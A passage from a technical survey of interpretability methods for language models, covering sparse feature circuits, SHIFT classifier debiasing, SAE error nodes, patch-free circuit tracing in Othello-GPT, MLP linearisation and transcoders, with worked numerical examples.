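Marks and colleagues looked most closely at prompts like "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not "teacher". They raised the node threshold until the Pythia circuit was small enough to label by hand. The resulting 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it reproduces only about a fifth of the model's performance.

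The graph has two pathways. Both start with features in the embeddings and early MLPs that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. In one pathway, these features promote matching verb forms in general. The other pathway carries the subject's number across a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Some features detect that the clause or phrase has begun, and others are active at its last token, where attention brings in the subject's number. Late features that favour either singular or plural verbs then raise the score of "have" over "has".

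The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with this one. Pythia seems to treat "that the teacher sees" and "near the cars" similarly, as interruptions between a noun and its verb. The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a clause overlap less with this circuit.

A 223-node circuit in Gemma 2 2B, also with a faithfulness of 0.21, has the same two pathways and an additional mechanism. Some features track the subject's number from token to token, staying active throughout a plural noun phrase but turning off on a singular phrase inside it.

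### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

If people can understand the features in a circuit, they should be able to remove the ones they object to. Marks and colleagues tested this with a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender, to train a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier should learn to distinguish profession or gender.

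Marks and colleagues then computed a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on this training set, using zero as the reference value for each node. The circuit contained 67 features. A person inspected each one, looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. One feature was active on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same one-sided data, with those features still set to zero.

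The table gives percent accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. For gender, the goal is accuracy near 50%, which is chance level. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
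| 55 neurons most tied to gender removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features most tied to gender removed | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The third and fourth rows use the balanced labels, which SHIFT doesn't have, to pick what to remove. Human judgement still did as well as the automatic choice of features, and better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing 43 of 46 features damaged the classifier, leaving profession accuracy at 76.0% and worst-group accuracy at 50.0%. Retraining raised these to 95.0% and 92.9%, very close to the results of training on balanced data.

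A later critique accepts the numbers but doubts that the task needed such an elaborate method. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing only the 10 features of the embedding SAE, which see single tokens without context, already gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies worked better still, and with the classifier moved to an earlier layer it reached 93.7% and 89.2% without any SAE. One reply to the post agrees with the main point but adds that SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. SHIFT still has one advantage over word deletion, because a person reading the circuit can notice an unwanted signal that nobody had thought of, whereas deleting words requires already knowing which ones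 to delete. The Bias in Bios experiment doesn't test that advantage, since everyone involved knew that the problem was gender.

### Circuits for thousands of behaviours

People had chosen the behaviours up to this point, but Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours in ordinary text, following a clustering method by Michaud and colleagues. It starts from places in The Pile, a large text corpus, where Pythia-70M predicts the next token correctly and with confidence. It skips cases where the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text, because the model could be copying. It represents each remaining case as a vector that describes the model's internal state, such as its activations, the estimated effects of its features, or the gradient with respect to its parameters. It then clusters similar vectors and uses each cluster as the dataset for one circuit, with the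 negative log-probability of the correct token as the metric.

This produced thousands of circuits. One cluster contains texts that count upwards, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". Its circuit combines features for moving to the next item in any sequence with much narrower features that detect when a particular number followed the same word earlier. Another cluster contains places where the next word is "to", as in "asked us to". Its circuit has two separate mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly and one for objects between the verb and "to", although predicting "to" looks like a single behaviour.

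Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an open problem. They inspected examples but had no measure of how many of the thousands were right.

### What the error nodes contain

Error nodes let a circuit account exactly for the model's activations, but they don't explain the part that the features miss. This would be less serious if the errors were random noise, since noise would probably have little effect on the model's output. The evidence suggests that they aren't random.

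*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a finding by Gurnee (2024) that SAE errors raise a model's loss more than random changes of equal size. It also describes two follow-ups in which this gap disappeared when SAE errors were compared with changes along the difference between two real activations, instead of changes in a random direction. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other changes in directions that the model uses. Even then, leaving an error out of a circuit can matter to the computation.

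Engels and colleagues measured how well a linear map could predict the error from the activation. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. A similar prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part of the error includes ordinary features that the SAE has not learned yet. The unpredictable part seems to be different, since its size in the middle layers stayed about the same when the dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable features. Yet both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size.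 If the pattern continues, larger dictionaries will shrink the error nodes but not remove them.

The post on the functional role of errors examines what they do in Gemma 2 2B's circuit for agreement across a relative clause. At the last token of the clause, the graph has a long chain of residual stream errors, each feeding mainly into the next. One explanation is that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and each layer's SAE misses the unfinished versions. If so, restoring the finished features should repair the damage from removing the errors.

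*What is the functional role of SAE errors* tests this prediction. Setting the errors at that token to their averages, in all but the last two layers, lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring only the feature that marks a plural subject, as specified in the first form of the hypothesis, was not enough. Much of the errors' effect on the output therefore seems to pass through a modest number of later features.

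This doesn't show that the errors hold unfinished features. They could equally hold ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older mechanisms that duplicate the main one. A commenter suggested that removing the errors leaves an activation so unusual that later layers malfunction. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Patching in the errors from the other prompt pushes the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the prompt.

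### Scaling up to in-context learning

Marks and colleagues expected training SAEs to be the main obstacle to using their method on larger models. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* that the method also needed changes. They studied in-context learning in Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. A model learns in context when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should continue with "slow".

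Earlier researchers had found that the activations at the arrows contain a task vector. Averaging these activations over many prompts and adding the result to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to express this vector in SAE features, but passing it through the SAE gave many irrelevant features and weakened its effect, partly because an average of many activations is unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. They instead optimized the feature weights directly for both good performance on the task and few active features. This removed 50–80% of the features and preserved the effect. The remaining features included task-execution features, which are active just before the model has to complete the task. About 90% of their total activation falls on the arrows.

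Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted the circuit method to find out what activates these features. They grouped tokens by role, such as input, arrow or output, and made one node for each feature in each role. They also measured the loss on every example after the first, not just on the last. When they used only the last answer, features that mattered for the task often appeared harmful, perhaps because simple copying had more influence on that answer. For the MLPs, they used transcoders instead of SAEs.

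The resulting circuits contained task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where an example shows the task completed. Switching these off also disabled the execution features, which is evidence that the detection features causally affect the execution features through the attention and MLP layers.

Grouping tokens by role hides differences between examples. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) kept the examples separate in a study of Gemma 2 2B and found that the model first interprets individual examples in light of others, then collects information about the task from them. The first step matters most when some examples are ambiguous.

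### Edges that hold only for the chosen prompts

All these graphs are specific to the prompts used to build them. An edge score multiplies the change in one feature by two gradients, and all three are computed on particular inputs. For an edge along the residual stream, part of the score doesn't depend on the prompt, because as long as the later feature is active, its direct response to the earlier feature is the dot product of its encoder direction and the earlier feature's decoder direction. An edge through an MLP has no such fixed part, because its gradient depends on which neurons are active.

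Testing whether the agreement circuit also holds in questions or lists would require writing new prompts and recomputing the edges. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Gemma 2, lists extending their algorithm to larger models as an open problem. Another open problem it lists is whether transcoders could yield input-independent circuits from the weights alone.

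## Tracing Othello-GPT without patching

The edges in a sparse feature circuit estimate how the output would change if a feature took another value. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had proposed a different approach a month earlier in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method divides a feature's activation on one input into the contributions of earlier features, without overwriting any activations.

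Othello-GPT was the test case for tracing circuits without patching. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the mover's colour. The model reads a list of moves and predicts a legal next one, with no training in tactics. Earlier researchers had shown that such a model tracks the state of the board, and that a linear classifier can read each square from its activations if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead of black and white.

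He and colleagues trained their own Othello-GPT, with six layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream, 512 neurons per MLP and about 1.2 million parameters. They didn't use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, because dropout encourages redundancy, making circuits harder to read.

### The case against patching

Patching mixes activations from different runs, so later layers may receive inputs unlike any they normally see. He et al. cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which compares two ways of corrupting a prompt for indirect object identification. Patching nearly restored the usual attention patterns of the heads that copy the name when tokens had been swapped for similar ones, but failed to do so when random noise had been added to the token embeddings. This is stronger evidence against noise than against patching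 in general, and Marks et al. use prompt pairs of the safer, token-swapping kind.

Another problem is that a model may compensate for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the model's top token, and late MLPs, which normally lower that token's score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing an attention layer that contributes 3 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.9.

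Earlier work on indirect object identification had called this "backup behaviour" and suggested dropout as the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) later removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction could account for it. For some tokens, the models did better without the head.

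A method that reads contributions from the intact run would give 3 in the example above. That is the right number for explaining how the model reached its output, but predicting the effect of removing the layer requires 0.9.

He and colleagues also object to the amount of compute patching requires, since their method evaluates only the module that produces a feature, not the whole model. But direct patching, which changes a feature at a module's input and recomputes only that module, has the same asymptotic complexity. Their comparison also omits attribution patching, which scores all features at once. They recommend their method as an efficient alternative to patching and don't claim it is better overall.

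### Where to put the dictionaries

To divide an activation into contributions, one first has to write the module's input as a sum of features. He and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries on everything that writes to the residual stream: the token embeddings, each attention output and each MLP output. Leaving aside biases, position embeddings and reconstruction errors, the stream at any depth is then

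$$x \approx \sum_{m} \sum_k f_k^{m}\, d_k^{m},$$

where $m$ runs over the modules that have written so far and $k$ over the features of each module's dictionary.

Dictionaries on the residual stream itself don't give such a sum. A single dictionary for all depths would have to fit activations that change from layer to layer. Separate dictionaries for each depth would describe the stream before and after a layer in different features, so subtracting one description from the other wouldn't show what the layer added. Marks and colleagues used residual stream dictionaries and had to remove the routes through attention and MLPs from their edge scores.

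Bricken et al. had trained their dictionaries on the MLP's neurons. He et al. rejected this option because it would multiply the number of dictionary parameters by 4 to 16. Some of the resulting features might also have no effect, because the MLP's output matrix maps the neurons to a smaller space and sends some directions to zero.

Reading features from module outputs has its own drawback, because the next layer may undo part of what a module writes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2. The outputs of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, even though nobody had removed anything. In a sum over modules, the original and the correction would appear as separate terms with opposite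 signs, so looking only at the largest positive contributions could be misleading.

The Othello dictionaries were also poor. Each had 1,024 features, but about 75% of them were never active in a large sample, leaving roughly 256 for a 128-dimensional space. In some late MLPs, close to 128 features, or about half of those in use, were active at once. He and colleagues attribute this to a sparsity penalty that was too weak and to the game itself, since describing a board takes many features at once. The weak penalty did make reconstruction nearly perfect, so they lost little by leaving out error nodes.

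### Approximate Direct Contribution

With attention patterns fixed, attention outputs are already linear in the earlier features. (He and colleagues also split the attention scores themselves, into contributions from pairs of features.) The MLP requires another step. Many activation functions, including ReLU, GeLU and SiLU, multiply their input by a factor that depends on it:

$$\sigma(u) = u\, g(u).$$

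For ReLU, $g(u)$ is 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For GeLU, it is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $u$, and for SiLU it is the logistic function. In each case $g$ acts as a gate on the neuron. The input to feature $j$ of the MLP's output dictionary, before its own bias and ReLU, is

$$z_j = e_j \cdot W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}}x) \odot g(W_{\text{in}}x)\big],$$

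where $e_j$ is the feature's encoder direction and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. He and colleagues compute the gates from the full input $x$, hold them constant, and replace only the other $x$ with a single feature's part of it:

$$\text{ADC}_j(f_k d_k) = e_j \cdot W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}} f_k d_k) \odot g(W_{\text{in}}x)\big].$$

They call this the Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC) of feature $k$. With the gates fixed, the MLP is linear, so the contributions of all the features and biases add up to $z_j$. The ADC is approximate because it treats the gates as fixed, although the features also determine which gates are open.

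For ReLU, ADC equals the feature's activation times the ordinary gradient. For smoother activation functions of the form $u\,g(u)$, the two differ because the derivative is $g(u) + u\,g'(u)$ and ADC drops the second term. For a GeLU neuron with input −0.75, the two terms are about 0.227 and −0.226, so the gradient is almost zero even though the neuron's output is −0.17. ADC uses only the 0.227, which multiplied by −0.75 gives exactly that output.

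RelP, the correction to attribution patching described earlier, uses the same substitution. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural network predictions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the rule for SiLU as $u$ times a frozen logistic function of $u$. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses frozen gates to shortlist neurons in Pythia before testing them causally. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses RelP to trace neurons related to distress in Gemma 3 27B, which is more than 20,000 times the size of Othello-GPT.

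### Freezing layer normalisation

He and colleagues also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, so each feature's vector can pass through separately and the results add up to the true output.

This leaves out one way in which a model responds to damage. Rushing and Nanda consider a head in the last layer, with no later attention or MLP to compensate for its removal. Let $S$ be the final divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it. The correct token's logit then changes by

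$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a useful head usually makes the stream shorter and the divisor smaller, which amplifies everything else. For example, suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

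### An example with two neurons

Suppose features A and B feed two ReLU neurons, which in turn feed a target feature.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input from A | +2 | +1 |
| Input from B | +1 | −3 |
| Total input | 3 (on) | −2 (off) |
| Weight to the target | +1 | −2 |

The target receives 3, all of it through neuron 1. Since neuron 2's gate is closed, A contributes 2 and B contributes 1.

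Direct patching gives the same result for A. Without A, neuron 1 receives 1 and neuron 2 stays off, so the target drops from 3 to 1. But without B, neuron 2 receives +1 and turns on. The target then gets $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2) = 0$, a drop of 3 instead of 1. B's main effect is to keep neuron 2 off, which ADC does not count.

### Two circuits on one board

The dictionaries contained every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with trained classifiers. The features mostly represent the current move in the first layer, the state of the board in the middle layers, and empty squares and legal moves in the last layer.

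He et al. examined a position in which White's disc from move 8 (counting both players' moves) had flipped a black one. A feature in the second layer's MLP represents the flipped disc as "mine". Its three largest contributors by ADC are first-layer attention features for moves 6, 7 and 8, which placed adjacent discs in a line. The attention heads also seem to supply each disc's owner, giving the pattern mine, theirs, mine. He et al. conclude that the MLP combines the three features like an AND gate, responding only when all of them are present.

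The contributions on one board aren't enough to show that the MLP acts as an AND gate. Suppose it computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, which is 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 if any is missing. When all three are present, each contributes 1, just as it would in a plain sum. The AND gate is a reasonable inference from the rules of Othello, but He and colleagues don't report removing one of the three inputs to see whether the feature turns off.

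The flipped disc then becomes part of a larger circuit. For the same position, He and colleagues traced the most active feature in the third layer's attention output, which represents a patch of six squares. Its three largest contributors come from different moves:

- At move 6, a feature marks a white disc as "mine", and it keeps that meaning at move 8 because White made both moves.
- At move 7, a feature marks several black discs as "mine" from Black's point of view, which the model treats as "theirs" at move 8.
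- At move 8, the feature for the flipped disc supplies the update.

One attention head carries the information from White's moves and another from Black's. In each case, that head accounts for 105% to 113% of the contribution, and the other heads contribute close to zero. He et al. suggest that one head specialises in the player's own moves and the other in the opponent's, so the change from "mine" to "theirs" depends on which head moves the information.

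These three contributors account for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the rest comes from other features with the same or similar meanings, so the readable diagram summarizes a much denser graph. Even in this small model, about 1,000 dictionary features are active in each residual stream. He et al. present the circuits as selected cases and make no claim about how Othello-GPT behaves in general.

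### The check against direct patching

For a broader test, He and colleagues examined 180 features, taking the three most active in each of the six MLP layers for ten games. They listed the five most important contributors to each feature by ADC and by direct patching, then divided the number of contributors on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four entries score 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four of the top five.

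This is encouraging, but it covers only strongly active features and which items appear in short lists, not the size of their contributions. It also doesn't show how well ADC matches full patching, in which the change passes through all the layers in between.

ADC failed on one feature in the fifth layer's MLP, where it gave most of the credit to the biases of two dictionaries. He et al. suspect that the cause is an OR gate of the form $c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the ReLU's input is −1 and its output is 0, so ADC gives all the credit to the constant 1 and none to either feature. Patching the features one at a time also fails in this case, because either one is enough to keep the ReLU's output at 0. If only $a$ is active, patching detects that removing it lowers $c$ from 1 to 0, but ADC still gives $a$ no credit.

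This is the same weakness as in the two-neuron example, where a feature acts by suppressing a neuron. He et al. argue that it matters less than it might seem, because suppression alone can raise a feature only up to a limit set by the biases, and the biases contributed little to most of the MLP features they examined.

### Linearising the MLPs of small language models

Around the same time, Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features by Using MLP Linearization*, tried a similar idea on two language models with one and two layers. They wanted an account of each feature that would hold beyond a single prompt. On a prompt that strongly activates feature $j$, they took the gradient

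$$v_j = \nabla_x\big(e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x)\big),$$

which is a direction in the residual stream before the MLP. They then compared this direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, a step they call de-embedding, to predict which tokens would activate the feature. Passing the direction back through an attention head's OV circuit gave a similar list for tokens that the head might attend to.

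Under ordinary inspection, one feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, but the token list also included a Hindi character. When Dunefsky and colleagues put that character in a prompt, the feature activated, though less strongly.

Another feature, for the "'t" in words like "doesn't", showed how linearisation could mislead. On one example, the linear estimate of attention's total contribution was only 0.34, excluding the token that marks the start of the text. But replacing the attention output with one from a prompt where the feature was inactive changed the feature's activation by 1.12. This may be because the replacement changed which neurons were active, an effect the gradient does not capture.

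The two-layer model was harder to trace. For a feature that marks the start of a value in a Python dictionary, apparently unrelated tokens such as "VERY" topped the list of those predicted to act on it directly. Moving the input gradually from the real token towards "VERY" first raised the feature's activation, as expected from the gradient, and then lowered it. Tracing the same feature back to the first layer's SAE gave 512 features with scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, far too many for a readable circuit.

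Dunefsky and colleagues also measured how much the gradient for this feature varied across 48 prompts. The average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.70 among the 24 prompts that activated the feature most, but only 0.11 between those prompts and the 24 that activated it least. A gradient from a strongly activating prompt therefore indicates little about why the feature stays inactive on other prompts.

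Their results on layer normalisation were mixed. For the "'t" feature, gradients from different prompts were much more similar when they froze the divisor than when they differentiated through it. Differentiating through it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the residual stream vector, which can be large in a small model. But when they compared the linear estimates with the effect of zeroing components, freezing helped for some features and hurt for others, and it failed completely for a feature that responds to "it is". They still recommended freezing where possible.

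They called the technique "useful but limited", and several of them soon moved on to transcoders. In their transcoder paper, Dunefsky and colleagues argue that circuits through the original MLP are either too large to handle or fail to separate local from general behaviour. Another attempt, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, trained sparse linear links between features on either side of an MLP in Pythia-70M and found that these links could model a large fraction of the features.

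He's group also changed its method. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the dictionaries on everything that writes to the residual stream but replaced the MLPs with transcoders, for much the same reason.

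## Transcoders: replacing the MLP with a sparse layer

Freezing an MLP's gates makes it linear on one prompt, but every new prompt needs new gates. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It is a wide layer with few active units, trained to predict the MLP's output from the same input. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues turned transcoders into a method for finding circuits. Other researchers had already tried the same kind of layer under different names.

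### Stretchers, distillation and predicted activations

Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, released SAEs for Pythia-70M and the code for training them. The code included an experimental "MLP stretcher" option, which they credit to a suggestion by Max Li. It builds on the idea, from work on superposition, that features sharing neurons in a small network might each get their own neuron in a large enough one. In their example, the original MLP has 512 inputs, 1,024 neurons and 512 outputs. The stretcher has the same inputs and outputs but 16,384 hidden units, and it is trained to match the MLP's output with few of them active. Marks and Mueller thought the results were "decent" but did not pursue the idea.

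*Sparse MLP Distillation*, an online research report, describes another early attempt with less encouraging results, in which a sparse layer imitates the second MLP of a small model trained on children's stories. The layer had four times as many units as the MLP. About 29% of them had nearly the same output direction as one of the original neurons, roughly one copy per neuron. These copies were no easier to interpret than the originals, yet they accounted for most of the layer's success in imitating the MLP. The layer's reconstruction error was at least 3.3, against 1.1 for an SAE. On a scale from 0 to 4, the copies averaged 1.2 for interpretability, the other units 2.8 and the SAE's features 3.2.

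The sparsity penalty may have been too weak. A commenter had trained similar layers on a four-layer model of the same kind and saw the copying almost disappear as the penalty rose. Even then, the sparse layers avoided 81% to 96% of the increase in loss that removing the MLP would have caused.

Anthropic's interpretability team was also working on the idea. A note by Adly Templeton and three colleagues in *Circuits Updates* (Olah, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse layers that use activations at one point in a transformer to predict those at a later point. One version used the MLP's neurons before the nonlinearity to predict the same neurons after it. Another, now called a transcoder, used the residual stream before the MLP to predict the MLP's output. The team had only begun to explore a third version, for attention. Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, though the team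 could not say whether they were better or worse than those of SAEs. The approach was attractive because the new layer's input weights multiply directly with the weights that earlier layers use to write to the residual stream, and its output weights with those that later layers use to read from it. This would extend the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues to MLPs.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) adopted this version and gave a procedure for tracing circuits with it in an April online post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. Their paper followed in June. They took the name "transcoder" from other researchers and could not establish who coined it.

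### One change to the autoencoder

Let $x$ be the vector that enters an MLP and $y = \text{MLP}(x)$ the vector that comes out. An SAE for the MLP's output computes its features from $y$, while a transcoder computes them from $x$:

$$f^{\text{SAE}} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\, y + b_e), \qquad f^{\text{TC}} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\, x + b_e).$$

Each has its own weights, but the decoder and the loss have the same form as before, with $y$ as the target:

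$$\hat{y} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The transcoder's task looks much harder than the SAE's. An SAE takes $y$ as input and reconstructs it from a few features, while a transcoder must compute $y$ from $x$ without access to the MLP's neurons, so it has to learn a sparse version of the MLP's computation.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction $e_i$ (a row of $W_e$) in the MLP's input space and a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_d$) in its output space. When an SAE is trained on the MLP's outputs, both directions of each feature lie in the output space. Someone tracing a circuit backwards from such an SAE feature still has to work through the whole MLP to reach the previous layer. With a transcoder feature, they can continue from its encoder direction.

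### From a changing gradient to a fixed weight

Multiplying a feature's activation by a gradient estimates its effect through a real MLP for one prompt only, because the gradient depends on the state of the neurons, which varies between prompts. For example, feature $i$ before the MLP might have an activation of 2 on two prompts. If the gradient of a later feature $j$ with respect to $i$ is 3 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, the estimated contribution of $i$ to $j$ is 6 on the first and 0 on the second.

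Now replace the MLPs with transcoders. The earlier MLP's output becomes $\sum_i f_i d_i + b_d$, plus an error, and the residual stream carries this sum forward to later layers. Feature $j$ of a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction. Leaving normalisation aside, its input before the ReLU is

$$z_j = e_j \cdot \Big(\sum_i f_i\, d_i + \text{rest of the stream}\Big) + b_j = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + \text{other terms}.$$

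The edge from $i$ to $j$ is the term that belongs to feature $i$:

$$\text{edge}_{i \to j} = \underbrace{f_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{the same for every prompt}}.$$

With a source decoder of $(1, 0.5)$ and a target encoder of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the weight is their dot product, $1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.0$. The edge is this weight times the source's activation, so an activation of 3 gives an edge of 3.0, an activation of 0.5 gives an edge of 0.5, and an inactive source gives no edge. Dunefsky and colleagues call the weight input-invariant because it is the same on every prompt.

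The edge is still an activation times a gradient, but the gradient is now a constant. All the nonlinearity is in the nodes, where each feature's ReLU determines whether the feature is active. An edge of 3.0 therefore doesn't guarantee that the target feature is active. If the bias and the other inputs add up to −4, the target's total input is −1 and it stays inactive.

With layer normalisation frozen, each prompt's divisor rescales all the edges into a feature by the same factor. A divisor of 2 would turn the 3.0 into 1.5. So the weights give the relative strength of the possible sources on any prompt, but not the absolute size of an edge.

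### What the weights add, and when they mislead

With transcoders, one can use the weights to see which earlier features affect a later one, without running new prompts. Patching on a prompt with a Polish surname, by contrast, cannot show whether English surnames would have the same effect. Dunefsky and colleagues computed the dot products of a layer 6 feature in GPT-2 Small with the decoder directions of all the layer 0 features. Two layer 0 features stood out, one that responds to pieces of Polish and other Slavic surnames, such as "kowski" and "owicz", and one that responds to English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". The layer 6 feature therefore appears to respond to surnames in general.

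However, a weight only gives the effect of a source per unit of activation. It doesn't show how often the source is active, how strongly, or with which other features. On one prompt that activated the surname feature, the three largest contributions from layer 0 came from other features. A weight of 2 from a feature with an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 from a feature with an activation of 8 contributes 4. Two features that never occur in the same text can also have a large weight between them, and that weight is noise.

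To find out how often this matters, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the sources of two features by weight and by average contribution over a dataset. For a layer 5 feature and its sources in layer 0, the two rankings shared six of their top ten. For a layer 8 feature and its sources in layer 2, they shared only three of the top ten and seven of the top fifty. Two features are too few for a general estimate, but the overlap for the second is low enough that the sources with the largest weights should count only as candidates. Checking the activations on real text shows which of them the model uses.

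### De-embeddings and the path search

Transcoders also simplify de-embedding, which ranks tokens by how strongly they would activate a feature. The score of token $t$ is $E_t \cdot e_j$, where $E_t$ is the token's embedding. Computing it requires no prompt, whereas linearised MLPs required a gradient from a particular prompt.

De-embeddings are most useful in layer 0, where GPT-2 Small's MLP seems to act as an extension of the embedding. For a feature in a later layer, the researchers usually listed the layer 0 features with the largest weights to it and de-embedded those. They identified the surname feature this way.

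Weights don't determine which connections matter on a given prompt. For that, Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts at a target feature and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the edges into the target from every active feature in every earlier layer, and keep the $k$ largest.
2. For each feature kept, compute the edges into it in the same way and keep its $k$ largest. This gives up to $k^2$ paths.
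3. Discard all but the $k$ most important paths, and repeat until the paths are as long as desired.
4. Merge the paths into a graph, adding up the values of paths that share a node or an edge.

The value of a longer path is the activation of its source times all the weights along the path. Suppose the feature that received 3.0 in the example above is active and has a weight of 0.5 to a final target. The path from the original source to that target then has the value $3 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The search also follows paths through attention heads, with their patterns frozen, so a path can continue through the OV circuit to an earlier token. Error nodes added at the end account for the transcoders' errors, the biases and the discarded paths, so that each node's value again equals the sum of the contributions it receives.

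This kind of search can miss an influence that is spread across many weak paths. Ten paths that contribute 0.3 each add up to 3, but each ranks below a single path that contributes 0.5. In a case study of a feature for the word "caught", Dunefsky and colleagues found that the search missed part of what the model computed.

### How well transcoders imitate MLPs

Transcoders would be of little use if they imitated the MLP poorly. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each transcoder and SAE, they measured the average number of active features and the language model's loss when the MLP's output was replaced with the transcoder's or SAE's. A stronger sparsity penalty gives fewer active features but a higher loss, so each method produces a curve of loss against active features. The transcoders' curves were as good as the SAEs' or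 better. This surprised the researchers, who had expected transcoders to do worse because their task is harder.

The curves also depend on training settings. The first experiments, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, used the same learning rate, $4 \times 10^{-4}$, for every SAE and transcoder. If that rate happened to suit transcoders better, it would produce a gap unrelated to the architecture. The safer conclusion is that transcoders are not clearly worse than SAEs, which is enough for the circuit method.

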